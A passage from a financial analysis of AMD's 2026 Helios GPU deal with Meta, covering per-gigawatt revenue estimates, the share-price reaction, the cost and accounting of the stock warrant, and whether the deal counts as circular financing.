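AMD had said more about the value of OpenAI's order, which is the same size. In October 2025, Hu expected that partnership to bring AMD "tens of billions of dollars in revenue". A month later, on AMD's third-quarter earnings call, Su described the potential as "well over $100 billion in revenue over the next few years" (AMD, 2025). At an investor conference in December, she again gave a figure of "double-digit billion" for each gigawatt (AMD, *UBS's 2025 Global Technology and AI Conference*, transcript, 2025).

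Su's November remark is the closest AMD has come to endorsing the higher figure. More than $100 billion from six gigawatts would mean at least $16.7 billion per gigawatt. She said the partnership would accelerate AMD's data-centre AI business "with the potential" to generate that revenue, but this could refer to OpenAI's purchases alone or to the growth of the whole business. Meta's chip may also be cheaper than the standard one OpenAI is buying.

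In a question on the February call, Vivek Arya put AMD's net income from the Meta deal at $30 billion to $35 billion. He didn't state the revenue he had assumed, but it was probably closer to $100 billion than to $60 billion. On $60 billion, his estimate would mean that AMD kept 50% to 58% of revenue as net income. AMD's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 54% in the third quarter of 2025, which would leave about $32 billion before AMD paid for research, staff or tax. On $100 billion, net income would be a more believable 30% to 35% of revenue.

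### An estimate from the price of a rack

A bottom-up estimate multiplies the price of a rack by the number of racks in a gigawatt. *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse With MI455X* (Mujtaba, 2026) gives the price of a rack as $5 million to $5.5 million, or about $69,000 to $76,000 per GPU, including its share of everything else in the rack. The rack counts below assume that each rack draws 245 kilowatts, as in the earlier power calculation.

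| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a gigawatt covers | Whole site, 40% overhead | Whole site, 20% overhead | Racks only |
| Racks per gigawatt | 2,900 | 3,400 | 4,100 |
| Price per rack | $5 million | $5.25 million | $5.5 million |
| Hardware per gigawatt | $14.5 billion | $17.9 billion | $22.6 billion |
| Six gigawatts | $87 billion | $107 billion | $135 billion |

Even the low case is well above $60 billion. At 3,400 racks per gigawatt, a total of $60 billion, or $10 billion per gigawatt, would mean a price of about $2.9 million per rack, which is 56% of the middle price. A total of $100 billion would mean $4.9 million per rack, just below the reported range.

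The estimate includes the CPUs, the switches inside each rack and the network cards, because they are part of Helios. It excludes the switches and cables that connect racks to each other. It also excludes the Venice and Verano processors that Meta buys for ordinary servers. Those could add a lot to the total, but AMD has not published their quantity or price.

One weakness of this method is that AMD does not receive the full price of a rack, since other companies build it. AMD acquired the server manufacturer ZT Systems but sold the factories to Sanmina in 2025 and made Sanmina its lead manufacturing partner for Helios. Part of the price goes to the builder's profit and to suppliers of power equipment, cooling and other parts. Assuming AMD keeps 80% of the price, its revenue in the middle case would be about $14.3 billion per gigawatt, or $86 billion in total. The difference between what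 Meta spends and what AMD earns could explain some of the gap between the press figures, although the Journal's figure was apparently for AMD's revenue.

The other weakness is that Meta is not buying standard racks, at least for the first gigawatt. If Ma and colleagues are right about the half-size chip, each rack should be cheaper, but more of them would fit in a gigawatt. Suppose 5,600 such racks fit, as in the earlier power table, and each costs half the standard price. A gigawatt then costs $14.7 billion, close to the low case. If each costs only a third, because the chip has a third of the memory, the total is $9.8 billion. A third is probably too low, since the racks would still need CPUs, networking and cooling, but the first gigawatt could plausibly cost a lot less than it would at the standard price.

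### Comparison with the cost of a whole data centre

Some estimates of the cost per gigawatt are much larger because they cover the whole data centre. On Nvidia's earnings call in August 2025, Jensen Huang estimated that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. That leaves $15 billion to $25 billion for land, buildings, power, cooling and other suppliers' equipment.

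If those other costs were the same for a site full of AMD hardware, a gigawatt would cost Meta about $33 billion to $43 billion in the middle case, and six gigawatts roughly $200 billion to $260 billion. The larger figure is closer to what the project would cost Meta, but most of the difference would go to builders, utilities and equipment makers, so it doesn't belong in the value of the AMD deal.

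Huang's estimate of $35 billion per gigawatt for Nvidia is another reason to doubt $10 billion for AMD. A challenger has to charge less, and Huang was speaking to investors, so he had reason to emphasise Nvidia's share of the money. His figure may also include more networking equipment. But a discount of more than 70% would be extraordinary for a chip that AMD presents as Rubin's equal. Huang's figure is about twice the middle case for AMD, so if anything the rack estimate may be too low.

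### What would raise or lower the total

The table shows how much some of the uncertainties could change the middle estimate of $107 billion, taking each one separately. The changes are made-up examples, except for the committed first gigawatt and Arya's value for the warrant.

| Change | Total |
|---|---|
| Meta stops after the first gigawatt | $18 billion |
| Meta stops after three gigawatts | $54 billion |
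| Meta gets a 20% volume discount on every rack | $86 billion |
| Each gigawatt costs 10% less than the one before | $84 billion |
| Each gigawatt costs 10% more than the one before | $138 billion |
| Memory costs $5 more per gigabyte and Meta pays the increase | $110 billion |
| The warrant counts as a $30 billion discount | $77 billion |

The deal's value depends most on how much Meta buys. The headline totals all assume six gigawatts, but Meta has committed to one. At the middle price, Meta would reach $60 billion after about 3.4 gigawatts, so the Reuters figure could turn out to be right if Meta buys only that much.

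The price per gigawatt could rise or fall with later generations of chips. Computing power gets cheaper over time, but this contract is measured in gigawatts of electricity. If an MI500 rack does twice as much work as a Helios rack on the same power, AMD can charge more for it and still give Meta cheaper computing, which would raise the price per gigawatt. Competition from Google's TPUs and Meta's own MTIA chips could lower it.

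Memory costs are a smaller risk to the deal's total value than to AMD's profit. Statementdog's summary of AMD's second-quarter call, *超微半導體 (AMD) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), lists swings in high-bandwidth memory costs as a risk to margins on AMD's AI products. A standard Helios rack has about 31,000 gigabytes of this memory, so an extra $5 per gigabyte would add about $155,000 to the cost of a rack, or 3% of its price. If AMD has agreed a fixed price with Meta, it absorbs that cost and the deal's value stays the same, but Meta pays more if the contract allows AMD to pass the increase on. The half-size chip would reduce the effect.

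If the warrant counts as a discount, it would considerably reduce the deal's net value. Arya valued the warrant at roughly $30 billion in February, and none of the totals reported in the press appear to subtract it.

AMD's later forecasts don't show the price per gigawatt, because they combine many customers and products. According to Statementdog, in the summer AMD expected data-centre revenue to more than double in 2027. Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026) reports that in November AMD forecast that its total revenue would grow more than 80% that year. Strong growth could reflect either a high price per gigawatt or a lower price with faster deliveries, and AMD also expects its server CPU sales to grow quickly.

 

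A total of about $100 billion is at least no longer out of proportion to AMD's business. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports data-centre revenue of $8.5 billion for the third quarter, or $34 billion a year at that rate. The middle estimate for Meta's order is about $21 billion a year if spread over five years.

Based on the evidence, the hardware for all six gigawatts would be worth roughly $85 billion to $135 billion, and AMD's own revenue would be somewhat lower. The Journal's figure of more than $100 billion is a reasonable estimate of the full order, and $60 billion is best read as the minimum that AMD's wording allows. The first gigawatt, the only part Meta has committed to buy, is probably worth $10 billion to $23 billion.

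## How did investors react, and what has AMD's share price done since?

AMD's shares closed at $213.84 on February 24, 2026, up 8.8% on the day. Fintool's *Meta and AMD Strike $100 Billion AI Chip Deal* (2026) reports that the shares had reached $214.89 before the exchange opened, 9.3% above the previous day's close of $196.60. The gain shrank to a little over 6% in early trading and then recovered. According to The Motley Fool's *Stock Market Today, Feb. 24* (2026), investors traded 79.8 million AMD shares that day, more than twice the recent average.

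Nvidia's shares slipped about 1% in early trading but finished 0.7% higher. Broadcom, which works with Meta on its MTIA chips, was down about 2% early on. Investors evidently didn't see the deal as a serious loss for Nvidia. Meta's infrastructure chief, Santosh Janardhan, told reporters that Meta would keep buying from other suppliers and that all the chipmakers would have "sort of a seat at the table".

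### The rise in dollars

AMD had about 1.63 billion shares, so a gain of $17.24 per share added about $28 billion to its market value. At the same closing price, the 160 million shares in Meta's warrant were worth $34 billion.

The $28 billion gain is already net of what investors expected the warrant to cost them, so subtracting the warrant's value from it would count the warrant twice and would not show that AMD gave away more than it gained. AMD published the warrant's main terms that morning, so anyone who paid $213.84 for a share could know that Meta might later receive up to 160 million new ones. If investors expected the warrant to cost them $15 billion (a number chosen only for illustration), a net gain of $28 billion would mean that they valued the rest of the deal at $43 billion.

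The $34 billion is also a poor measure of what the warrant was worth that day. The warrant was worth less than 160 million ordinary shares because Meta had not earned any of them and could stop buying GPUs after one gigawatt. If Meta does earn them all, AMD's share price will have reached $600 at some point, and the shares could be worth far more than $34 billion.

Some of AMD's $28 billion gain probably had nothing to do with Meta. *The AI love-hate trade roars* (Choe, 2026) describes a general rebound from the day before, when fears about AI's effect on other industries had pushed the market down. The Nasdaq Composite index rose 1%. If AMD would have risen by the same percentage without the deal, the deal accounts for about $25 billion. Intel, which had signed no deal with Meta, rose 5.7%. If AMD would have matched that rise instead, the deal accounts for only about $10 billion. The Intel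 comparison probably understates the deal's effect, because the deal may itself have lifted Intel and the wider market by making demand for AI hardware look stronger.

The day's trading shows that investors thought the deal made AMD's existing shareholders better off, even after allowing for the warrant. It can't show that they were right, because they didn't know the price per gigawatt or the vesting schedule, both of which are still private.

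### What analysts said

In a Reuters story carried by Virginia Business, Matt Britzman of the investment firm Hargreaves Lansdown called the order "a vote of confidence" in AMD's next AI hardware, but thought that giving up a 10% stake suggested AMD "could be struggling to generate organic demand". Dan Coatsworth of AJ Bell, another investment firm, was more worried about the sector, saying the return of circular transactions gave investors "something else to worry about". The Motley Fool, which disclosed that it owned AMD shares and recommended them to readers, thought the deal boded well for the stock.

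Britzman's doubt about demand was reasonable in February. It looks weaker now that Anthropic and Microsoft have chosen Helios without a disclosed warrant, although AMD promised to invest in Anthropic. In October, according to IT之家's *AMD股价创历史新高！CEO苏姿丰称AI芯片需求非常旺盛* (2026), Su said demand was still far above what AMD could supply. She has an obvious interest in saying so, and she was speaking of computing in general, so her remark doesn't show whether Meta would have ordered as much without the shares.

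By the autumn, analysts who liked the stock often gave reasons other than Meta. Bank of America raised its price target, its estimate of what the shares should be worth, to $720 on September 25. The Bull's *AMD Shares Hit All-Time High As Price Target Raised* (2026) reports that the bank cited a surge in demand for CPUs from AI agents.

### From $197 to $649 and back to $451

AMD's share price more than tripled from the day before the deal to early October, then fell by almost a third by December 4.

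| Date in 2026 | Share price | Kind of price | Change since February 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 23 | $196.60 | Close | |
| February 24 | $213.84 | Close | +9% |
| Early May | about $413 | Close | +110% |
| June 15 | about $558 | Day's high | +184% |
| September 21 | $613.31 | During trading | +212% |
| October 6 | $649.42 | Record close | +230% |
| October 21 | $552.72 | Close | +181% |
| November 3 | about $484 | Close | +146% |
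| November 5 | $404.40 | Close | +106% |
| November 12 | $594 | Day's high | +202% |
| November 24 | $413.27 | Close | +110% |
| December 3 | $490.43 | Close | +149% |
| December 4 | about $451 | Close | +129% |

The June high came during a broad rally in chip stocks, which took AMD's market value above $900 billion for the first time (Moadel, 2026, *AMD Jumps 8% to a Record High, NVIDIA Climbs 4%*). Investors then became less enthusiastic as they questioned how much the largest technology companies were spending on AI and worried about oil prices and interest rates. The shares fell after AMD's August results. Its revenue forecast was above Wall Street's estimates, but many investors had hoped for more.

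AMD's shares recovered quickly. On September 21, AMD passed $600 and a market value of $1 trillion for the first time, according to Milwaukee Sun's *AMD joins $1 trillion club as shares surge to record high*. "Money is moving back into the AI trade," said Thomas Hayes of Great Hill Capital. The stock closed at a record $649.42 on October 6 and briefly touched about $658 that day. It was at $620.68 on October 8, according to Bannon's (2026) *Advanced Micro Devices (NASDAQ:AMD) Stock Price Down 3.9%*, but had dropped well below $600 by October 21.

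By November 3, the shares had lost just over a quarter of their value in four weeks. In the same month, AMD and Meta had given investors good news about their partnership, including that the first Helios racks were running. The shares moved little at first on the third-quarter results, closing about 1% higher on November 4. The next day they fell 17.3%, from $488.78 to $404.40 (Lincoln, 2026, *Advanced Micro Devices (NASDAQ:AMD) Stock Price Down 17.3%*).

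Su called the market "short-sighted" during that drop. Two trading days later the shares had recovered the whole loss and stood at about $509. Phillips (2026), in *Lisa Su Called the Market 'Short-Sighted' as AMD Crashed 17%*, attributes the recovery to an upgrade from the investment bank Oppenheimer and a new order from Google Cloud. The recovery didn't last. EconoTimes' *Advanced Micro Devices Shares Rise 3.12%, Remain Below Nov. 12 High* (2026) gives a high of $594 on November 12 and a low for the month of $370.40.

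AMD's valuation helps explain such large swings. In September its shares cost about 41 times the earnings analysts expected over the next year, compared with about 16 times for Nvidia. At that price, investors are paying mostly for profits AMD has yet to make, so a modest change in their expectations can move the shares a long way. According to International Business Times' *AMD Stock Tumbles 8% For A Second Straight Day* (2026), AMD's shares had previously fallen at least 35% from a record high on six occasions since 1980, and each time they then fell at least another 41%. Six cases are too few to support a forecast, and the company was much smaller and weaker in most of them.

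### How much of this was due to Meta?

Very little of the rise can be traced directly to the Meta deal. The shares gained $17 on the day of the announcement and about $453 between February 23 and October 6, so that day accounts for about 4% of the total. The deal may have contributed more than that, because investors could have raised their estimate of Meta's order as Helios came closer to shipping, and the order may have persuaded other customers to sign. But the largest daily price moves had other explanations.

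The table compares AMD on four of those days with the PHLX Semiconductor Index, a widely used measure of chip stocks. The index figures for November and December come from *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (Ehsan, 2026).

| Date | AMD | Chip index | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 21 | +9.6% | +2.7% | Renewed interest in AI stocks |
| November 5 | −17.3% | −12.3% | Political fears |
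| November 24 | −8.9% | −7.9% | US trade restrictions |
| December 4 | −8.0% | −6.4% | Report on OpenAI's revenue |

On September 21, AMD and Intel both rose much more than the index, with Intel gaining 11.8%. The two companies compete mainly in CPUs, so demand for server CPUs explains that day's gains better than anything to do with GPUs. Milwaukee Sun also reports that AMD was taking CPU business from Intel. Meta buys a lot of AMD's CPUs, but so do many other companies.

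AMD's falls in November were largely part of wider declines in chip stocks. The fall on November 5, two days after the US midterm elections, was part of the worst sell-off in chip stocks since 2020, according to Moadel (2026) in *AMD Jumps 8%, Intel and NVIDIA Climb 5% as Chip Stocks Rebound*. On November 24, shares in 30 of the 32 other large chip companies counted by International Business Times also fell, after the US government barred an Nvidia customer and a unit of Alibaba from buying advanced AI chips. AMD fell more than the index both times, as highly valued stocks often do.

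AMD's shares rose when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, because a weaker Nvidia might leave more business for its rivals, but they were down 9% the following afternoon. MarketWatch's *AMD and other chip stocks slide* (2026) attributes the drop to investors' growing worry that the AI industry, which also buys AMD's chips, would lose Nvidia's financial support.

The fall in AMD's share price on December 4 comes closest to showing how investors judge its large customer deals, though the news concerned OpenAI rather than Meta. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, almost 20% below its internal target. International Business Times' *AMD Stock Tumbles Nearly 8% as Report on OpenAI Revenue Shortfall Hits* (2026) argues that the news hurt AMD more than many other companies because OpenAI might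 delay its chip purchases. That is plausible, but AMD fell only 1.6 percentage points more than the index, and Broadcom fell 7.8%. Nvidia also fell 7.8%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026), although it had a separate problem, a late quarterly report.

AMD has still done better than most chip stocks. Its shares set their record in October, more than three months after the index peaked on June 22. On December 4 they were 31% below that record, while the index was 36% below its own. Strong CPU sales and new customers such as Anthropic, Microsoft and Google Cloud probably explain much of the difference. Meta's order probably helped too, but share prices alone can't show how much.

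### Why the price matters to Meta

Unlike in an ordinary supply contract, a fall in AMD's share price raises the cost of Meta's GPUs after counting the shares. If the tranches are equal, Meta earns a sixth of the warrant for each gigawatt. That sixth was worth about $17 billion at the October 6 close, nearly as much as the estimated price of a gigawatt of standard Helios racks, and $12 billion at the December 4 close. Meta couldn't have cashed in at the October price, because no shares had vested, but the difference between the two values shows how much the discount can vary.

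Whether Meta gets the shares also depends partly on AMD's share price. The stock would have to rise by a third from $451 to reach the final threshold of $600 again, unless the autumn peak already counts. That peak would easily have met the threshold on a five-day average, but almost certainly not on a three-month average, since the stock spent at most about a month above $600.

This means the share price can affect Meta's orders. When AMD's shares are high, Meta has a strong reason to buy a second gigawatt, and that order would probably raise the shares further. When the shares are low, Meta's reward is smaller and it may not receive all of it, so it has less reason to choose AMD over Nvidia or Google. Investors who then expect fewer orders will pay less for AMD's shares. The effect may be weak, because Meta also has to consider how well the chips work and how soon it needs them.

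The warrant also ties Meta's reward to how AMD's other customers perform. When AMD's share price fell after OpenAI missed a revenue target, the 160 million shares lost about $6 billion in value in a day, although Meta had nothing to do with the miss.

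## What does the warrant cost AMD's shareholders?

The warrant costs AMD almost no cash. AMD's other shareholders bear the cost by giving up part of the company, and that part becomes more valuable as the share price rises. The 160 million shares were worth about $31 billion just before the announcement and would be worth $96 billion at $600 a share, the price AMD's stock has to reach before Meta can earn them all.

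On AMD's February conference call, BofA's Vivek Arya told Su that AMD was giving away roughly $30 billion of stock and getting $30 billion to $35 billion of net income in return, "so it seems like an even swap". He asked where the added value was.

Arya's comparison, if anything, favored AMD, because it counted the profit from all six gigawatts but valued the shares at that week's price. To earn that profit, AMD would give up shares worth $96 billion at the final threshold, about three times his profit estimate. If Meta stops after one gigawatt, AMD gives up far fewer shares but also earns far less.

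### Does the deal raise earnings per share?

Su first answered that the deal was "very accretive" to AMD's earnings, meaning it would raise earnings per share even after AMD issued the new shares. Hu had made the same claim about non-GAAP earnings, which exclude items AMD selects.

Arya's own numbers support them. He estimates a profit of $6 billion to $7 billion a year over five years, or about $38 to $44 for each of the 160 million new shares. AMD aims to earn more than $20 a share within three to five years, a target Hu repeated on the call. If AMD earns $20 a share, adding shares that each bring in about $40 raises its earnings per share. They would still rise if AMD made only $4 billion a year from Meta, or $25 for each new share.

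But this test is easy to pass, because it assumes that AMD would otherwise have earned nothing from the same production capacity. Su said on the call that the supply chain was tight, and by November AMD's management said that demand exceeded supply, according to Eastmoney. If AMD can sell every GPU it makes, another customer might have bought the GPUs going to Meta, perhaps without asking for a warrant. The Meta order would then add little profit, while the warrant would cost just as much. However, AMD could not be sure in February that demand would stay so strong, and a firm order from Meta probably made it safer to reserve factory capacity early.

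The test also leaves out what happens after the order ends. AMD profits from the deal only while Meta keeps buying, but the new shares are permanent. If AMD earns $20 a share each year, the owners of 160 million shares are entitled to $3.2 billion of its annual profit, including profit from laptop chips and other products unrelated to Meta.

A better test is whether the deal raises AMD's value enough to offset the dilution. The full warrant adds 9.8% to AMD's share count, so the other shareholders break even if AMD ends up worth 9.8% more than it would have been without Meta's order. At $600 a share, that increase is $96 billion. On Arya's estimate, profit from the order would cover about a third of it. The rest would have to come from later orders, other customers or better software.

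### What AMD gets besides profit

Su seemed to accept part of this reasoning when she told Arya to "look beyond just these particular economics". She expected the partnership to bring in revenue, make AMD's software more mature, and add value to its future products. If she is right that at least 95% of the software work will carry over to other GPUs, Meta's engineers will be improving products that AMD sells to other customers.

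AI may be making Meta's help with AMD's software less valuable. In November, Su told analysts that AMD's new ROCm 10 software could find and fix bottlenecks automatically, cutting weeks of engineering to hours, according to Eastmoney. AMD might therefore have closed much of the software gap without paying a customer to help. Running thousands of racks in production should still expose faults that a tuning tool would miss, and few customers besides Meta can offer that scale.

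Bob O'Donnell of Technalysis Research told Reuters that the incentives had contributed to some of AMD's sales, but that pent-up demand for a serious alternative to Nvidia was the bigger factor (quoted in Colliander). If he is right, AMD could probably have won much of this business with a smaller warrant.

Hu's point that Meta's chip needs little extra development spending is believable, but the saving is small next to the warrant. AMD spent $2.4 billion on all its research and development in the first quarter of 2026, and a sixth of the warrant was worth more than twice that at the share price before the announcement.

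On the call, Srini Pajjuri of RBC Capital Markets asked whether the $20 earnings target already included the Meta deal. Su said she "wouldn't say" AMD had specifically built it in when it set the target in November 2025, but AMD left the target unchanged. A company that expected the deal to add billions of dollars a year to its profit might have raised the target. This is only weak evidence that AMD expected the deal to add little, because a target of "more than $20" already allows for higher earnings.

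### A discount that grows with AMD's share price

The warrant works much like a price discount. If its unpublished tranches are equal, Meta earns about 26.7 million shares for each gigawatt.

The table compares the value of those shares with AMD's revenue and profit from a gigawatt. The revenue figure is $14.3 billion, the middle estimate from the earlier rack-price calculation. The profit figure is about $5.4 billion, a sixth of Arya's estimate.

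| AMD share price | Value of the shares per gigawatt | Compared with revenue | Compared with profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $197 (before the deal) | $5.2 billion | 37% | 1.0 times |
| $484 (November 3, 2026) | $12.9 billion | 90% | 2.4 times |
| $600 (final threshold) | $16.0 billion | 112% | 3.0 times |

At a share price of $600, the warrant shares would be worth more than everything AMD received for the hardware, though this depends on an uncertain revenue estimate. If AMD instead brings in $20 billion per gigawatt, the discount is 26% at the lowest share price in the table and 80% at the highest.

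Arya's profit figure may also be too high. In the second quarter of 2026, AMD's data-centre business had an operating margin of 31%. The same margin on $14.3 billion would give an operating profit of $4.5 billion per gigawatt, less than the shares were worth even in February. The margin on Meta's order could be higher, since AMD has already paid for most of the chip's development. But AMD expected its non-GAAP gross margin to fall from 56% to about 55% in the fourth quarter, as Helios shipments grew, so the new racks may be less profitable than its other products.

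AMD could have offered Meta an ordinary rebate of $5.2 billion per gigawatt. That would have cost the same as the warrant valued at the February share price, and less than half as much as the warrant valued at the November 3 price. Unlike a rebate, the warrant also has no limit on its value. If AMD's stock reached $1,000, each gigawatt would earn Meta shares worth $26.7 billion, more than the highest estimate of the hardware's cost.

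The warrant has one advantage over a rebate, which AMD would owe however its stock performed. The warrant costs AMD most when its stock is doing well and least when it is doing badly. If Helios failed and the shares fell to $80, Meta might earn no more shares, and any it had already earned would be worth much less. That protection has some value for a company taking a big risk on a new product, but it is hard to believe that it was worth a discount with no upper limit.

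### Do the other shareholders gain first?

Su's best argument was that Meta gets its shares only if AMD's other shareholders have gained too. At $600 a share, someone who owned AMD stock before the deal would have roughly tripled their money.

If AMD is worth $600 a share after issuing all of Meta's shares, the same total value divided among only the old shareholders would be about $659 a share. A shareholder who started at $197 would therefore have given up $59 of a possible $462 gain, or 13%. That shareholder still comes out ahead if Meta's order added more than $59 to the price, but loses the full $59 if AMD would have reached $659 without it.

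The final threshold gives shareholders the most protection. AMD's stock has to rise by about 25% a year to go from $197 to $600 in the five years of the warrant, far more than stocks usually gain. If investors pay that much because Meta's racks work well and other customers have followed, then Su is right, and both Meta and AMD's shareholders gain.

But AMD's share price passed $600 less than eight months after the announcement, when the company had barely begun to deliver Meta's GPUs. If the warrant's terms count that rise, Meta will have met one of the conditions for vesting because of other people's enthusiasm for AI.

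Gains can also disappear, as they did after the October record. If the share price has to pass $600 only once, the final tranche would still dilute shareholders who bought at that record price, even if they had gained nothing by the time Meta finished buying.

Su's argument is weakest on the lower share price thresholds, because AMD has not disclosed them. If the first threshold were $400, shareholders would have doubled their money before Meta earned anything. If it were $220, the rise in AMD's share price on the day of the announcement would have covered most of the required increase.

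In February 2026 AMD gave Su a share award that, like Meta's warrant, has a top share-price hurdle of $600. The award gives her a reason to avoid wasteful dilution, since issuing more shares tends to lower the price of each one. But it also encourages her to favor large, eye-catching deals that lift the stock quickly, whether or not they make money in the long run. The matching hurdle is not suspicious in itself, because OpenAI's warrant had already used $600 in October 2025. A weakness of both her award and Meta's warrant is that a general boom in AI stocks could help them pay out.

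### How AMD accounts for the warrant

The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets US accounting rules, generally requires a company to treat shares it gives a customer as a reduction in the price of the goods. The company deducts the shares' value from its revenue, unless the customer provides a separate product or service in return. It does this gradually, as it records the sales that count towards the shares, so AMD can start making deductions before a tranche vests.

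AMD deducts the warrant's value on the day it was granted from its revenue. This value is lower than the full price of the shares because AMD's share price may not reach the levels the warrant requires. If the shares later become more valuable, AMD doesn't reduce its revenue further.

If the company classes the warrant as equity, it keeps the warrant at its original value in the accounts and doesn't record the later increase. If it classes the warrant as a liability, meaning something it owes, it has to revalue the warrant every quarter and report the change as a gain or loss elsewhere in its income statement.

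AMD said in its first-quarter 2026 report that it would treat Meta's and OpenAI's warrants as liabilities until they met certain conditions to be classified as equity, but it did not specify the conditions. While the warrants are liabilities, a rise in AMD's share price reduces its reported profit.

As a hypothetical example, say the warrant was worth $150 a share when AMD granted it and $450 a share at the end of a quarter in which AMD shipped a tenth of a gigawatt. If the tranches are equal, AMD accounts for about 2.7 million shares that quarter. It deducts their original value, $400 million, from revenue and records the $800 million increase since then as a separate loss. If AMD ships nothing the next quarter and the value falls to $400 a share, it records a gain of about $133 million.

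In this example, the original discount is $4 billion for a full gigawatt. AMD's revenue would be noticeably lower than Meta's payments, but it would not turn negative, as Plug Power's did in 2020.

### The first charge

AMD recorded its first cost for the warrants, $1,097 million or 66 cents a share, in the third quarter of 2026. That amount covers both customers' warrants, and AMD has not published how much of it was for Meta's.

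The cost appeared in AMD's accounts that quarter because AMD had started to ship the GPUs that count towards the warrants. No shares had vested by the end of the quarter, although AMD had explained in its first-quarter report that the warrants had no effect on its accounts because none had vested.

AMD's earnings under US accounting rules (GAAP) were $2.428 billion, or $1.46 a share, according to dpa-AFX's *Advanced Micro Devices Inc. Announces Advance In Q3 Profit* (2026). Without the charge, they would have been about $3.5 billion before any effect on tax, so the warrants cut AMD's profit by almost a third. The charge also exceeded the $990 million AMD recorded for all employee share awards in the first half of the year.

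International Business Times calls the charge a "warrant revaluation", and Eastmoney calls it an adjustment to fair value. The charge was therefore probably the increase in the warrants' value since AMD granted them, with the original value already deducted from revenue. This fits the revenue figures, since the sales of AMD's three divisions add up to its $13.4 billion total with no separate deduction for the warrants.

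The $1,097 million charge was large compared with AMD's quarterly profit but tiny compared with the whole commitment. At AMD's late-September share price of around $600, it equals the full value of about 1.8 million shares, or the rise in value of about 2.6 million shares since signing. Both share counts are less than 1% of the 320 million shares in the two warrants.

Hu expects the quarterly revaluations to grow, according to Colliander. As AMD ships more GPUs, each change in its share price will apply to more shares. If the tranches are equal, it would apply to about 53 million shares once AMD has shipped a gigawatt to each customer. If those shares were still a liability, a $50 rise in the stock over a quarter would produce a charge of $2.7 billion, more than AMD's GAAP profit for the third quarter. AMD's share price moved by $84 in one day in November.

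### Is it fair to leave the charge out?

AMD excludes the charge from its non-GAAP earnings, which were $2.09 a share in the third quarter. Most analysts use the non-GAAP figure.

There are good reasons to show the charge separately. AMD paid no cash, and the size of the charge depends mainly on the stock market. A rise in AMD's stock could make a quarter with higher chip sales and better margins look terrible in the GAAP accounts, while a crash would produce an equally misleading gain. Excluding these gains and losses makes it easier for investors to see how well AMD's products are selling.

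The warrant's cost is non-cash, but shareholders still bear it through dilution. To cancel out the dilution from one tranche, AMD would have to buy back 26.7 million shares, which would have cost $12.9 billion at the November 3 price. The company had $13.1 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and its board had authorised only another $9.2 billion of buybacks.

The cost is also recurring, because AMD will probably report gains or losses on the warrants every quarter for years, as long as they remain liabilities. Non-GAAP earnings include the sales AMD won partly by offering Meta shares but exclude the growing cost of those shares, which makes the sales look more profitable than they are.

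Companies often defend this kind of exclusion by arguing that new shares already reduce earnings per share, because the profit is divided among more of them. That argument works reasonably well for employee awards, and AMD's second-quarter share count included 27 million shares that employees might receive. But it included none for Meta or OpenAI, and the third-quarter count, at about 1.66 billion, was almost the same. The non-GAAP figure of $2.09 therefore left out both the $1.1 billion charge and the shares behind it. If AMD had divided the same profit among all 320 million extra shares as well, the figure would have been about $1.75. That overstates the dilution so far, since AMD has yet to receive most of the revenue that would earn Meta and OpenAI those shares, but the gap gives an idea of what the non-GAAP figure could be missing.

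The exclusion is fair for comparing AMD's operations from quarter to quarter, provided that AMD has deducted the original discount from revenue, but it makes non-GAAP earnings a poor measure of whether the Meta deal is profitable. Hu's promise that the deal would raise non-GAAP earnings per share was therefore easier to keep than it sounded, because for the first few years that measure includes revenue from Meta's orders but little of the cost of giving Meta shares.

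## Is the deal circular financing?

Circular financing means that a supplier gives money or equity to a customer. Meta's deal fits this broad definition because AMD promised Meta shares for buying GPUs. Most critics worry about a narrower case, in which a supplier gives a customer cash that comes back as sales. No AMD cash went to Meta in February 2026. In October AMD pledged to buy $1 billion of Meta's stock, so some of AMD's cash may now come back as sales, but the sum is small compared with what Meta spends on chips.

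### What the critics say

If a chipmaker funds its own buyers, its sales figures are hard to interpret. In MarketWatch's *Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom could buy Meta shares* (2026), Devon Coombs, who teaches finance at Santa Clara University, argues that investors need to know how much revenue represents "independent customer demand" and how much depends on investments from companies in the same ecosystem. Suppliers that mistake subsidised orders for independent ones may build more capacity than customers will pay for with their own money.

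Critics also fear that losses would spread. In a slump, a chipmaker that owns part of its customer would lose sales, and its investment would shrink too. Rana Foroohar of the Financial Times, writing mainly about Nvidia, considers in *This is the problem with the circular AI economy* (2026) what would happen if the "Jenga tower" of the company's vendor financing collapsed. Vendor financing is the older and more general name for a supplier helping its customers to pay.

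Two international institutions raised similar concerns in 2026. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, listed circular deals among the systemic risks in its June annual report, along with heavy AI spending and poorly disclosed pledges of assets, according to Constantin (2026), in *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets*. In October, the International Monetary Fund ranked an AI correction among the top risks to markets, and the Fund's Jason Wu was particularly worried about the $1.4 trillion of circular deals, according to Stan (2026), in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*.

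BIS staff have also tried to measure the practice. In *Circular relationships among AI firms*, Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026) looked at investments that AI firms made in other AI firms between 2021 and 2025. In 16.1% of these deals, the two firms also had a supply relationship. Those deals accounted for 46.4% of the money and were, on average, about four and a half times as large as the rest. Frost and colleagues, whose views are their own and not the bank's, see ordinary business reasons for such ties, such as securing scarce inputs, but think the ties make the industry more opaque and add to the risks for the wider economy.

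AMD's warrants attracted the same label. Dan Coatsworth of AJ Bell called Meta's deal circular on the day it was announced. *The Chip-Tier Verdict* (2026), an issue of the investor newsletter Filings Intel Digest, describes the warrants as "vendor financing structured as equity", but praises them as a smart trade by AMD. ABI Research is more careful, noting that Nvidia took stakes in its customers, whereas AMD's customers can earn a stake in AMD.

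### Where the cash, chips and shares go

Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a start-up, and the start-up spends all of it on the chipmaker's GPUs. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of revenue, but that money only replaces the cash it invested, and it has also paid to make the GPUs. It has in effect swapped GPUs for shares in the start-up, and if the start-up fails, it will have given the GPUs away.

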